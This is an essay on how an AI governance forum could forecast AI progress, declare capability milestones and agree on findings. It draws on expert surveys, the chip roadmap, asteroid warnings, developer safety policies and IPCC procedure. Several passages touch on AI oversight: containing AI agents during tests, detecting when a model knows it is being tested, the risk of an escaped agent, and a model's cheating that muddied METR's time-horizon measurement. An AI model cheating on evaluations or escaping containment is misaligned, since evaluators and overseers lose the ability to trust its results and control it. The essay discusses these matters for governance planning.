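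The experts who agreed to join differed from the group the institute invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 14% of the initial target group but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of that group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for both imbalances and found that the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't replace the missing laboratory employees' knowledge of unreleased models.

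A median alone also doesn't show how much experts disagree or how unsure each of them is. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Across the questions that asked for ranges, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A forum should publish both, because a government might ask a divided panel what each side knows, whereas more discussion may not help a panel whose members are all unsure.

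LEAP also shows how easily a careful panel can misreport its results. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked members to forecast what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. The institute wanted a question it could eventually score, but it reported the answers as the probability of each kind of progress. The two quantities differ because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate can still expect a tenth of the panel to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* reports that the institute corrected its wording but maintained that its major findings stood. The critique recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.

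### Why the AGI dates differ

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

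AI Impacts, a research group, has asked a similar question since 2016. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

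Metaculus is a website where anyone can register forecasts and revise them at any time. In late July 2026, the median forecast on the site for the arrival of the first general AI system was October 2032.

| | What has to happen | Condition | Who answers | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 | Invited experts | 2050 |
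| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | Authors at leading AI venues | 2047 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | One system passes a long conversation test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a model car | None comparable | About 1,900 volunteers | 2032 |

Much of the gap comes from differences in what each forecast requires. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be unable to do most office jobs, because the tests don't require it to work independently for long periods. But Metaculus also requires the system to assemble a model car, which makes its definition harder to meet because robotics lags behind. AI Impacts includes physical tasks. LEAP leaves them out but requires success in every non-physical occupation, so one profession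 that is hard to automate could delay the date by years.

LEAP's date also looks earlier than it is because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Under that condition, the experts' median forecasts are a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional 50% point would be around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it puts LEAP's date about ten years after AI Impacts'.

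The respondents differ too. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, which may make its forecast date earlier. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition of AGI gave a median estimate of a 25% chance by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT's release, so some of the difference comes from timing.

Wording alone can have an even larger effect. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task, although an occupation is hardly more than a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to the first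 number one sees.

A forum shouldn't average these dates. It can learn more from changes within one series, especially if the same people answer each time. AI Impacts mostly surveyed different researchers in each round, so its 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 could have come from researchers changing their minds or from a different mix of respondents. LEAP can separate these effects because some of its experts answered in both 2025 and 2026. Among them, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%.

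### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of LEAP's short-term forecasts can already be checked. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the article that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A score based on so few problems is noisy, but the forecast still missed by a wide margin.

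The next spring, the experts' median forecast was that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel had also predicted that AI would score 75% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest problems.

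An earlier contest had the same problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of their questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that both underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, the superforecasters more so. Skill in forecasting world events didn't help much with a technology that was improving exponentially.

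Not every group has predicted slower AI progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at a survey of predictions for 2025. The survey's combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

These misses don't prove that the AGI dates are too late, because benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's usefulness at work. But they give governments a reason to plan around more than the median. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about a 20% chance overall. A government that needs ten years to prepare would find that estimate more useful than the median of 2050.

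AI systems could help a forum update its forecasts more often. In September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest on world events, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters were ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the selected ten.

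A forum that gives advice needs to forecast the effects of that advice, such as how a reporting law would change the number of serious incidents. Such forecasts are harder to make than ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on if-then questions than on ordinary ones. Until newer tests show otherwise, a forum could use AI systems for weekly estimates of its indicators and rely on people to forecast the effects of its advice.

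### The semiconductor roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Progress followed this trend so closely that the US Semiconductor Industry Association later adopted it for a formal roadmap, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues note.

The association began that work in 1992, when engineers from competing chip makers met with suppliers, academics and government researchers to plan the next 15 years. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the first full edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) followed in 1999. Working groups revised it every year.

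The engineers started with the chips they wanted to be able to make in each future year. They then worked out what every part of the process would have to achieve, such as how fine a line the printing machines must draw or how thin an insulating layer must be. The results went into tables, with a row for each requirement and a column for each year. The colour of a cell showed how ready the industry was:

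- White: factories could already meet the requirement
- Yellow: engineers knew a solution but had not yet brought it into production
- Red: nobody knew a solution that would work in a factory

Engineers used the term "red brick wall" for the point where a table turned solid red. Around 2000, for example, the tables turned red a few years ahead because the insulating layer inside transistors was becoming so thin that current would leak through it. Researchers already had candidate materials to replace it, and in 2007 Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator.

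A new chip factory can't operate if its printing machines arrive two years before the chemicals and masks they need. Each supplier risks building something nobody is ready to buy. The roadmap let suppliers all aim for the same year, while chip makers still competed over how to meet the requirements and what to sell. The published editions stated that they were only for assessing technology and did not consider individual products. This limit mattered because rivals who agree on prices or output can break competition law.

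The last edition appeared in 2016. By then only four companies made the most advanced chips, down from about two dozen in the early 2000s. These large firms could negotiate directly with suppliers and had more reason to keep their plans secret. Shrinking transistors had also become harder and more expensive, and the makers of phones, data centres and sensors wanted different things from their chips, so a single schedule for miniaturisation no longer suited everyone.

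In 2016, the engineering association IEEE launched a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. It starts from what computers will have to do and works back to the components. The Semiconductor Industry Association turned to setting research priorities with American partners.

The frontier AI industry resembles the chip industry of 2016 more than that of 1992. A few companies lead, they keep their methods secret, and their products have many uses. A forum would therefore struggle to persuade them to share a detailed technical schedule.

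### The AI roadmap of 2019

American AI researchers wrote their own roadmap in August 2019, led by Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) set goals for 2040, with milestones after 5, 10 and 15 years. Four of these milestones show how hard such targets are to judge.

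| Milestone | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems extend their initial knowledge and behaviour to fit a particular environment | 2024 | On time |
| Memory systems retrieve knowledge across tasks and keep track of how uncertain it is | 2024 | Missed |
| At least 20% of maintenance and extensions happen through users' interaction with the system | 2024 | No evidence that it was met |
| AI systems understand long, complex events with many actors, such as a film, "through analogy and abduction" | 2034 | Early, in part |

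The first milestone was easy to reach. In 2023 ChatGPT's users could already give it standing instructions and build custom versions with their own files, and the milestone is worded so loosely that a much simpler system might have qualified.

Models in 2024 could retrieve information from many sources, but they failed the part about uncertainty because they often stated false information with confidence. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 low scores for long-term memory, which supports this conclusion.

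Nobody appears to have collected data on the maintenance milestone, although it specifies a number and so should be the easiest to judge. It is also unclear what would count as maintenance, because engineers now ask models to write much of their companies' code. An engineer who does this is both using the system and maintaining it.

In February 2024, Google showed its Gemini 1.5 model answering questions about a 44-minute silent film, ten years ahead of the roadmap. One demonstration can't establish that a model understands films in general. The milestone also specifies a method, abduction (reasoning to the best explanation), and it is hard to tell whether a neural network uses it. Gil and Selman emphasized explicit stores of knowledge and combining different kinds of reasoning. Large language models reached some of the same results by other methods, so a forum that tracked only the planned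 methods would have missed this progress.

The semiconductor roadmap was revised every year, so its engineers would have noticed problems like these at the next revision. Gil and Selman's roadmap was a single report, and no companies or suppliers had organised their work around its dates.

### Whether a roadmap causes progress

People sometimes call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry spent billions of dollars to keep up with it. If the industry's roadmap caused the progress, chips should have improved more slowly before the roadmap existed, and the industry should have met its agreed targets. The record only partly supports each prediction.

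Chips had followed Moore's trend for more than 25 years before the first roadmap, so the roadmap can't have started it. But progress sped up in the 1990s. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001, and manufacturers began making them in 1999. Each company may have taken the published date as its rivals' plan and tried to beat it. Strong demand for personal computers could also explain the faster progress, and there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare against.

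The industry also missed some agreed targets badly. The 2001 edition projected processor speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010, but heat kept ordinary processors below 4 gigahertz. Later editions scheduled a move to larger silicon wafers for around 2012, but it never happened, partly because companies could not agree on who should pay for the new equipment. The roadmap probably helped a great deal when the main difficulty was getting many firms ready at the same time, but it could not overcome physical limits or make an unprofitable investment worthwhile.

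Even a partial effect is a problem for a forum concerned with safety. If it published a schedule for AI that can do research without people, with a list of the obstacles, it would show every laboratory where to work and how fast its rivals might move. A forecast such as LEAP's should have a weaker effect, since it assigns no tasks and suppliers don't plan around it, but it could still attract investors or alarm a rival government. Dates set by companies can also influence what those companies announce. OpenAI declared its "research intern" in the month its chief executive had suggested a year earlier. The target may have sped up the work, led the company to interpret the definition generously, or both.

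A forum could publish only probabilities for dangerous abilities and reserve its roadmap for safeguards. The roadmap could be a table in which each row is a requirement, such as containing an AI agent during a test or detecting when a model knows it is being tested. The columns could be levels of ability instead of years, because the timing is so uncertain. The requirement in one cell might be a test environment that can contain an agent able to work independently for a week. The cell would be red if nobody had shown how to build one, so everyone could see that the safeguard was likely to arrive later than the ability it was meant to control.

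This would copy the most useful part of the chip roadmap, but not its commercial incentives. A supplier who solved a red problem in chip-making could expect every major manufacturer to buy the solution. AI companies have some reason to pay for containment, since an escaped agent can damage their business, but less reason to pay for a test that might delay a profitable release. Governments or foundations would have to fund much of that work. Better safeguards could also speed up AI development, because a company that trusts its containment may be willing to train more capable agents.

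## Declaring a milestone and tying it to action

A roadmap arranged by levels of ability is useful only if somebody says when AI has reached the next level. This takes three separate decisions. Evaluators decide whether a measurement has crossed the threshold. The forum decides whether to declare the milestone, which means endorsing the finding and telling governments, developers and the public. Then somebody with authority over a model, a budget or a law decides whether an action is due.

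People often merge the decision to declare a milestone with the decision about how to respond, which makes both worse. If a declaration automatically stops a model's release, evaluators know that their judgment of a few doubtful test runs could cost a company millions, so they may interpret those runs in the company's favor. A government that does not want to act may dispute the measurement, because that is easier than admitting it has chosen to do nothing.

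### False alarms and missed alarms

The decisions also need different thresholds, because some actions cost far more than others. Suppose a forum suspects that a new model can break into computer networks without human help. If it can and nobody responds, criminals will use it to do $400 million of damage. Delaying the release until the safeguards are ready costs $20 million and prevents all the damage. Publishing a notice costs $1 million and gives network owners time to prevent $100 million of the damage. The table shows the average cost of each choice in millions of dollars, with the cheapest in bold.

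| Chance that the model has the ability | Do nothing | Publish a notice | Delay the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **2** | 2.5 | 20 |
| 2% | 8 | **7** | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | **16** | 20 |
| 10% | 40 | 31 | **20** |
| 50% | 200 | 151 | **20** |

With these figures, the forum should publish a notice once the chance passes 1%, and the developer should delay the release once it passes about 6%. At 10%, nine out of ten delays would prove unnecessary, but delaying would still do the least harm on average, because a missed alarm does twenty times as much harm as a needless delay.

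The table leaves out that false alarms can lead people to ignore later notices. If half of the network owners ignore the next notice for this reason, it will prevent only $50 million of damage, and the threshold for publishing it rises from 1% to 2%. Real losses are much harder to estimate than these invented ones, but even a rough estimate can show that a notice and a delay should have different thresholds.

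### How asteroid warning works

Astronomers already use separate thresholds for warning and acting. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks asteroids that might hit Earth and issues warnings. In early 2025 it had 61 members, including observatories, space institutions and independent astronomers from 28 countries. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), whose members are mostly space agencies, considers how to respond in space. Both groups came out of United Nations recommendations in 2013.

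Three centres calculate the chance of an impact: one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one at the European Space Agency (ESA), and an Italian service called NEODyS. To explain a threat to the public, astronomers use the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. It combines the likelihood of a collision with the damage it would do. NASA publishes the full wording, which comes down to this:

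| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Practically no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | A somewhat close pass; a collision is very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision that could devastate a region |
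| 5 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | A very close encounter with a large object within a century, with an unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 8 | Red | A certain collision, with local destruction |
| 9 | Red | A certain collision, with regional devastation |
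| 10 | Red | A certain collision that could threaten civilisation |

Astronomers later changed the wording to reduce needless alarm. Space.com's *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* reports that levels 2 to 4 originally described objects "meriting concern" but now describe objects meriting attention by astronomers. The new wording also explains that further tracking usually lowers the level to 0.

The scale ignores how much time is left before the possible impact, so it can't show when to start preparing. For that, the two groups use three thresholds from 2017, which SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out:

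- IAWN warns of any object larger than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact.
- Preparations on the ground should begin for an object larger than 20 metres with more than a 10% chance of impact within 20 years.
- SMPAG should start planning space missions for an object larger than 50 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years.

SMPAG described the 1% figure as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late. If the probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 warnings at that level will end without an impact. Ground preparations have a higher threshold because emergency planners need to know roughly where the asteroid could land. The threshold for space missions combines a low probability with a long horizon because missions take many years to prepare.

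### Asteroid 2024 YR4

IAWN issued its first real warning in January 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, two days after it passed Earth. The three centres soon estimated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), written for NASA, uses interviews with 36 experts and about 900 emails to reconstruct what happened next.

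By December 31 the asteroid was at level 1 on the Torino scale, a rating given to an asteroid two or three times a year. Few people outside the group that tracks orbits noticed. Astronomers at a NASA infrared telescope in Hawaii could have studied its composition until January 2, but nobody had told them about it. NASA has since experimented with automatic alerts at level 1, which take little effort to send and so suit a weak signal.

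The chance of impact normally falls as observations accumulate. This time it kept rising, but the asteroid was not moving closer to a collision course. Suppose it could pass anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3% of the line. Better observations then shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3%. Once observations rule out the part of the line that contains Earth, the chance drops to zero. The real calculation is more complicated, but the probability can rise and then drop in the same way.

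On January 27 all three centres agreed that the chance had passed 1%, which put the asteroid at level 3. No object had ranked so high since Apophis in 2004. NASA informed other US agencies the next evening, and IAWN sent its notice on January 29. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passed it on to member states a day later.

IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. An object at the upper end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. IAWN said the chance could rise to "a couple tens of percent" by the time the asteroid faded from view in April, but would more likely drop back below 1%.

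At a meeting in Vienna on February 4, IAWN's steering committee decided to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid disappeared from view (IAWN, 2025). The committee set the rule for an all-clear while that chance was still rising, before it could know how soon it would need the rule.

SMPAG met in the same city over the next two days and concluded that it was too early to act, according to its *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). It would keep watching and reconsider in late April or early May, or sooner if the threat grew. By then astronomers would have nearly all the data they could get before 2028, and mission planners would have lost little time.

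A full moon stopped observations from February 9 to 15. When they resumed, the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed some of the largest telescopes. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how IAWN helped observatories avoid duplicating each other's work while keeping enough overlap for independent checks. On February 18 NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1%, while ESA's was 2.8% and NEODyS's was 2.3%. Two days later NASA's estimate was well below 1%. IAWN gave the all-clear on February 24 in its *Final Notification* (2025), which put the chance at 0.004%.

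The asteroid attracted well over 100 news reports, and each of NASA's updates on X received hundreds of thousands of views. Journalists kept asking why the number changed. One newspaper's redrawn map of possible impact sites included countries that were not on the original, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. Borzych considered the public messaging a success on the whole, since most coverage gave the facts without sensationalism. But he was working for NASA at the time and based his judgment on the coverage, so it is hard to know how well the public understood the risk.

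### What the split achieved

Because warning and planning were separate, IAWN could publish an alarming number without committing anyone to an expensive mission, and SMPAG could wait without disputing the number. The best estimate of the asteroid's size was a little above 50 metres, so the planning threshold had arguably been met, but the agencies treated the threshold as guidance. If the rule had been automatic, they would have begun designing a mission in February and stopped before the end of the month.

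A body with this kind of discretion can always avoid spending money by saying that action is premature. SMPAG reduced this risk by setting a date for its next decision. But the chance of impact fell, so nobody found out whether the agencies would have acted if it had stayed high. NASA engineers later studied a mission that would launch in December 2025 to inspect the asteroid before its next approach. The analyst who led the work said current technology did not allow such a fast response, so even a timely warning can leave governments with few options.

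The estimate converged because astronomers know the laws that govern an asteroid's motion. The asteroid followed a single path whatever people said about it, and each good observation narrowed the range of possible paths. But no equation predicts harm from an AI model's test score. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. More runs of the same test would have made each of METR's three figures more precise, but they wouldn't have shown which one to believe. A warning about AI can also change the outcome, because the developer may add safeguards or criminals may take an interest in the model.

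Another difference is that astronomers could stop worrying about the 2032 date once they had ruled out an impact. But if a forum wrongly warns that a model has some ability, the developer's next model may have it a few months later. So when the forum gives an all-clear, it should name the model version covered and say when it will test again. It would also have to set its own deadlines, because it would have no natural ones like the full moon or the asteroid fading from view.

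### Developers that judge themselves

In AI, a single company often makes all three decisions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cyber abilities in the company's own safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later, it began giving selected customers access. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

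OpenAI had written the definition of Critical, judged the evidence, made the declaration and chosen the restrictions. This had some advantages, since the company knew more about Astra than anyone else did and could act before the model was released. It also took precautions before it was certain, much as IAWN issues a warning when an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Earlier that year, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity purely as a precaution.

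The weakness is that outsiders mostly learn about the models a company places above a threshold. They have little way to check a decision that a model falls just short, such as Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons. A company can also benefit from declaring a threshold crossed, because a label such as Critical advertises how capable the product is. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra independently, but it reported its results on September 28, after customers had access.

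A forum could treat a developer's verdict on a milestone as provisional, as astronomers treat the first calculation of an orbit. The developer would remain free to act at once on its own judgement, but it would hand over its evidence within a few days so that at least one other team could repeat the most important tests before the forum declared anything.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to have outsiders check any declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology that would end at that point, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Simon Willison, a software developer who has traced the history of the clause, quotes a report that an earlier agreement tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. A court could apply that definition more easily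 than most, but profit is a poor measure of whether AI matches people across cognitive work.

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that "an independent expert panel" would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and it would keep some rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. The announcement did not define AGI or say who would choose the experts.

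The procedure sensibly separated the decisions. OpenAI would make the claim, the panel would judge it, and the contract already specified much of what would follow. As late as February 2026, the companies said the process for AGI had not changed.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the contract two months later, before the panel had any public case to decide. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A declaration of AGI would no longer end Microsoft's exclusive rights, because Microsoft has none, and would not stop the payments.

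The panel therefore appears to have lost its purpose. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reads the new terms as the end of the AGI clause. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* is slightly more cautious and calls the wording about progress "an apparent reference" to the clause. This is an inference from the published terms, since the full contract is private.

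Both companies could afford good lawyers and had billions of dollars at stake, yet they replaced the milestone with calendar dates, which are much easier to enforce than a judgement about AGI. A forum concerned with safety can't do the same, because a dangerous ability may arrive well before or after any date it picks. It would need a milestone precise enough for a contract or a law, such as the completed version of OpenAI's research intern.

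### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an early and influential set of if-then commitments by a developer. It defined levels of ability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

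Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company now publishes safety roadmaps, and it releases risk reports every three to six months. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). If one careful company stops alone, its rivals still build the dangerous model, and the careful company has less influence over how people use it. Anthropic also reported that the old policy had not produced agreement about how risky particular models were, especially in biology, and that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep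 what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the old policy with stronger safeguards and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. Legislators in California and New York later built on the idea. But he thinks Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and that it is now "basically giving up on hard commitments". If a company relies on its own judgment that a release is worth the risk, it can usually find an argument for releasing.

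The two sides disagree mainly about whether a company that pauses can influence the others. The spread of safety frameworks shows that rivals sometimes follow, although writing a framework costs much less than halting a profitable product. No leading developer has yet paused for long, so Anthropic's prediction that rivals would carry on is plausible but untested. The critics' argument about reliability is stronger, because competition is most intense when models are improving quickly, which is also when a pledge to pause is most likely to matter.

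One company's decision doesn't prove that every advance commitment will fail. The safeguards part of Anthropic's policy held up better than the commitment to pause, perhaps because safeguards let the company keep selling its models. But outsiders can't plan around a promise that a company can rewrite on its own. By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions in under three years, four of them since the February overhaul, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

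### Commitments that depend on rivals

Kaplan objects to acting alone, so a forum could help companies act together. Several developers could each promise to take the same step when the forum declares a milestone, provided that named rivals have made the same promise. For example, they could agree not to release any model that can attack networks on its own until an outside team has tested its containment. No signatory would then fall behind another by keeping its promise.

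Companies that signed could still lose ground to one that refused, and a promise among competitors to hold back products could break competition law unless a government approved it. A law that applied to every developer would deal with both problems, at least within one country. Either way, the companies would need a neutral body to decide when the promise or law takes effect, because each would otherwise be tempted to say its own model fell just below the threshold.

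The forum could tie only the least burdensome steps directly to its declaration. On the day it declares a milestone, it would notify governments, ask a second team to repeat the tests and tell the organisations most at risk. Those with the authority to delay or restrict the model would have to meet within, say, two weeks and either act or set a date to decide again. The forum should also publish in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw the declaration, as IAWN did on February 4, while the chance of impact was still rising.

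## How a forum agrees on its findings

A forum's members have to agree on what to say before it can publish an assessment or declare a milestone. In climate science, the IPCC has spent more than thirty years refining a procedure for this. Governments choose the questions, researchers write the report, and governments then negotiate the summary.

### How the climate panel writes a report

A report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget, under procedures that the IPCC (2013) has amended several times. Governments can therefore influence a report before it is written. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in outlines to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

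Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and elected officials in each working group select them. These officials can also select experts whom nobody nominated. They must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, normally with at least two authors from developing countries on each team.

The authors' first draft goes to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment, and at least six unless the governments decide otherwise. A revised draft then goes to both experts and governments for at least eight weeks. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who have no part in writing it and help the authors deal with the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* puts the scale of this work at 782 authors, 66,000 scientific articles and almost 200,000 review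 comments.

Governments then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, which usually takes a week. The authors sit on a podium and answer objections. If a few countries object to a sentence, they talk to the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many countries object, the chair sets up a formal contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If they still can't agree, governments can record the disagreement or delete the passage.

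### Who has the last word

Authors are responsible for the chapters of an IPCC report, and governments only "accept" them. An IPCC fact sheet (2024) defines acceptance as agreeing that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. The cover must say that governments have not approved the contents in detail.

Governments and authors share control of the summary. According to De Pryck, governments generally cannot change a statement without the authors' consent, because that would expose the IPCC to severe criticism, but they can agree among themselves to delete it. Authors therefore have more power to block false statements than to prevent true ones from being deleted. As a last resort, they can resign. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to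 resign, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

After governments approve a summary, the authors may change the chapters to make them consistent with it. Two conditions limit how far governments can alter the science this way. The summary must already match the facts in the chapters, and the authors must list their changes in writing.

### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use fixed terms to describe how sure they are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two separate scales. Confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high", describes how well evidence and expert agreement support a finding. Likelihood describes the probability of an outcome:

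| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A coin shows why the scales are separate. Someone who has tossed it ten thousand times can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while a person who has never seen it might also answer 50%, but only because they know nothing about it. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express such ignorance. If the evidence is limited and experts disagree, authors should say so instead of giving a level of confidence.

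An AI forum could apply this language to the claim that time horizons double every four to seven months, the range the UN panel reported. The evidence covers many models, and the trend persisted when outsiders changed METR's assumptions. But METR made most of the measurements and has few human completion times for its longest tasks. A forum might call this medium evidence with high agreement and write: "The length of self-contained software tasks that the best models complete half the time has doubled every four to seven months (medium confidence)."

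A forecast needs the likelihood scale. In November 2026 the best models could finish tasks of about 40 hours. A month's work is about 160 hours, which is two more doublings. Those would take eight months at the fast end of the range and fourteen at the slow end. Models would reach month-long tasks by the end of 2027 if the doubling time stayed below roughly six and a half months. If the forum's members gave this a 75% chance, they would call it "likely". But the guidance reserves likelihood terms for cases where confidence is high, so the forum should first get a second organisation to measure the trend.

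A forum would use neither scale for the broader claim that AI's ability to do ordinary jobs is growing just as fast, because few people have measured this and they disagree. It would instead report "limited evidence, low agreement", from which a minister would learn more about what is known than from a doubling time.

In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood notes critics' complaints that authors applied the terms inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. "Likely" also covers everything from two chances in three to certainty. A forum should print the number next to the word whenever it has one.

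Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a judgement before the discussion starts. This takes almost no effort, and the forum could keep the notes to see how much the meeting changed people's minds.

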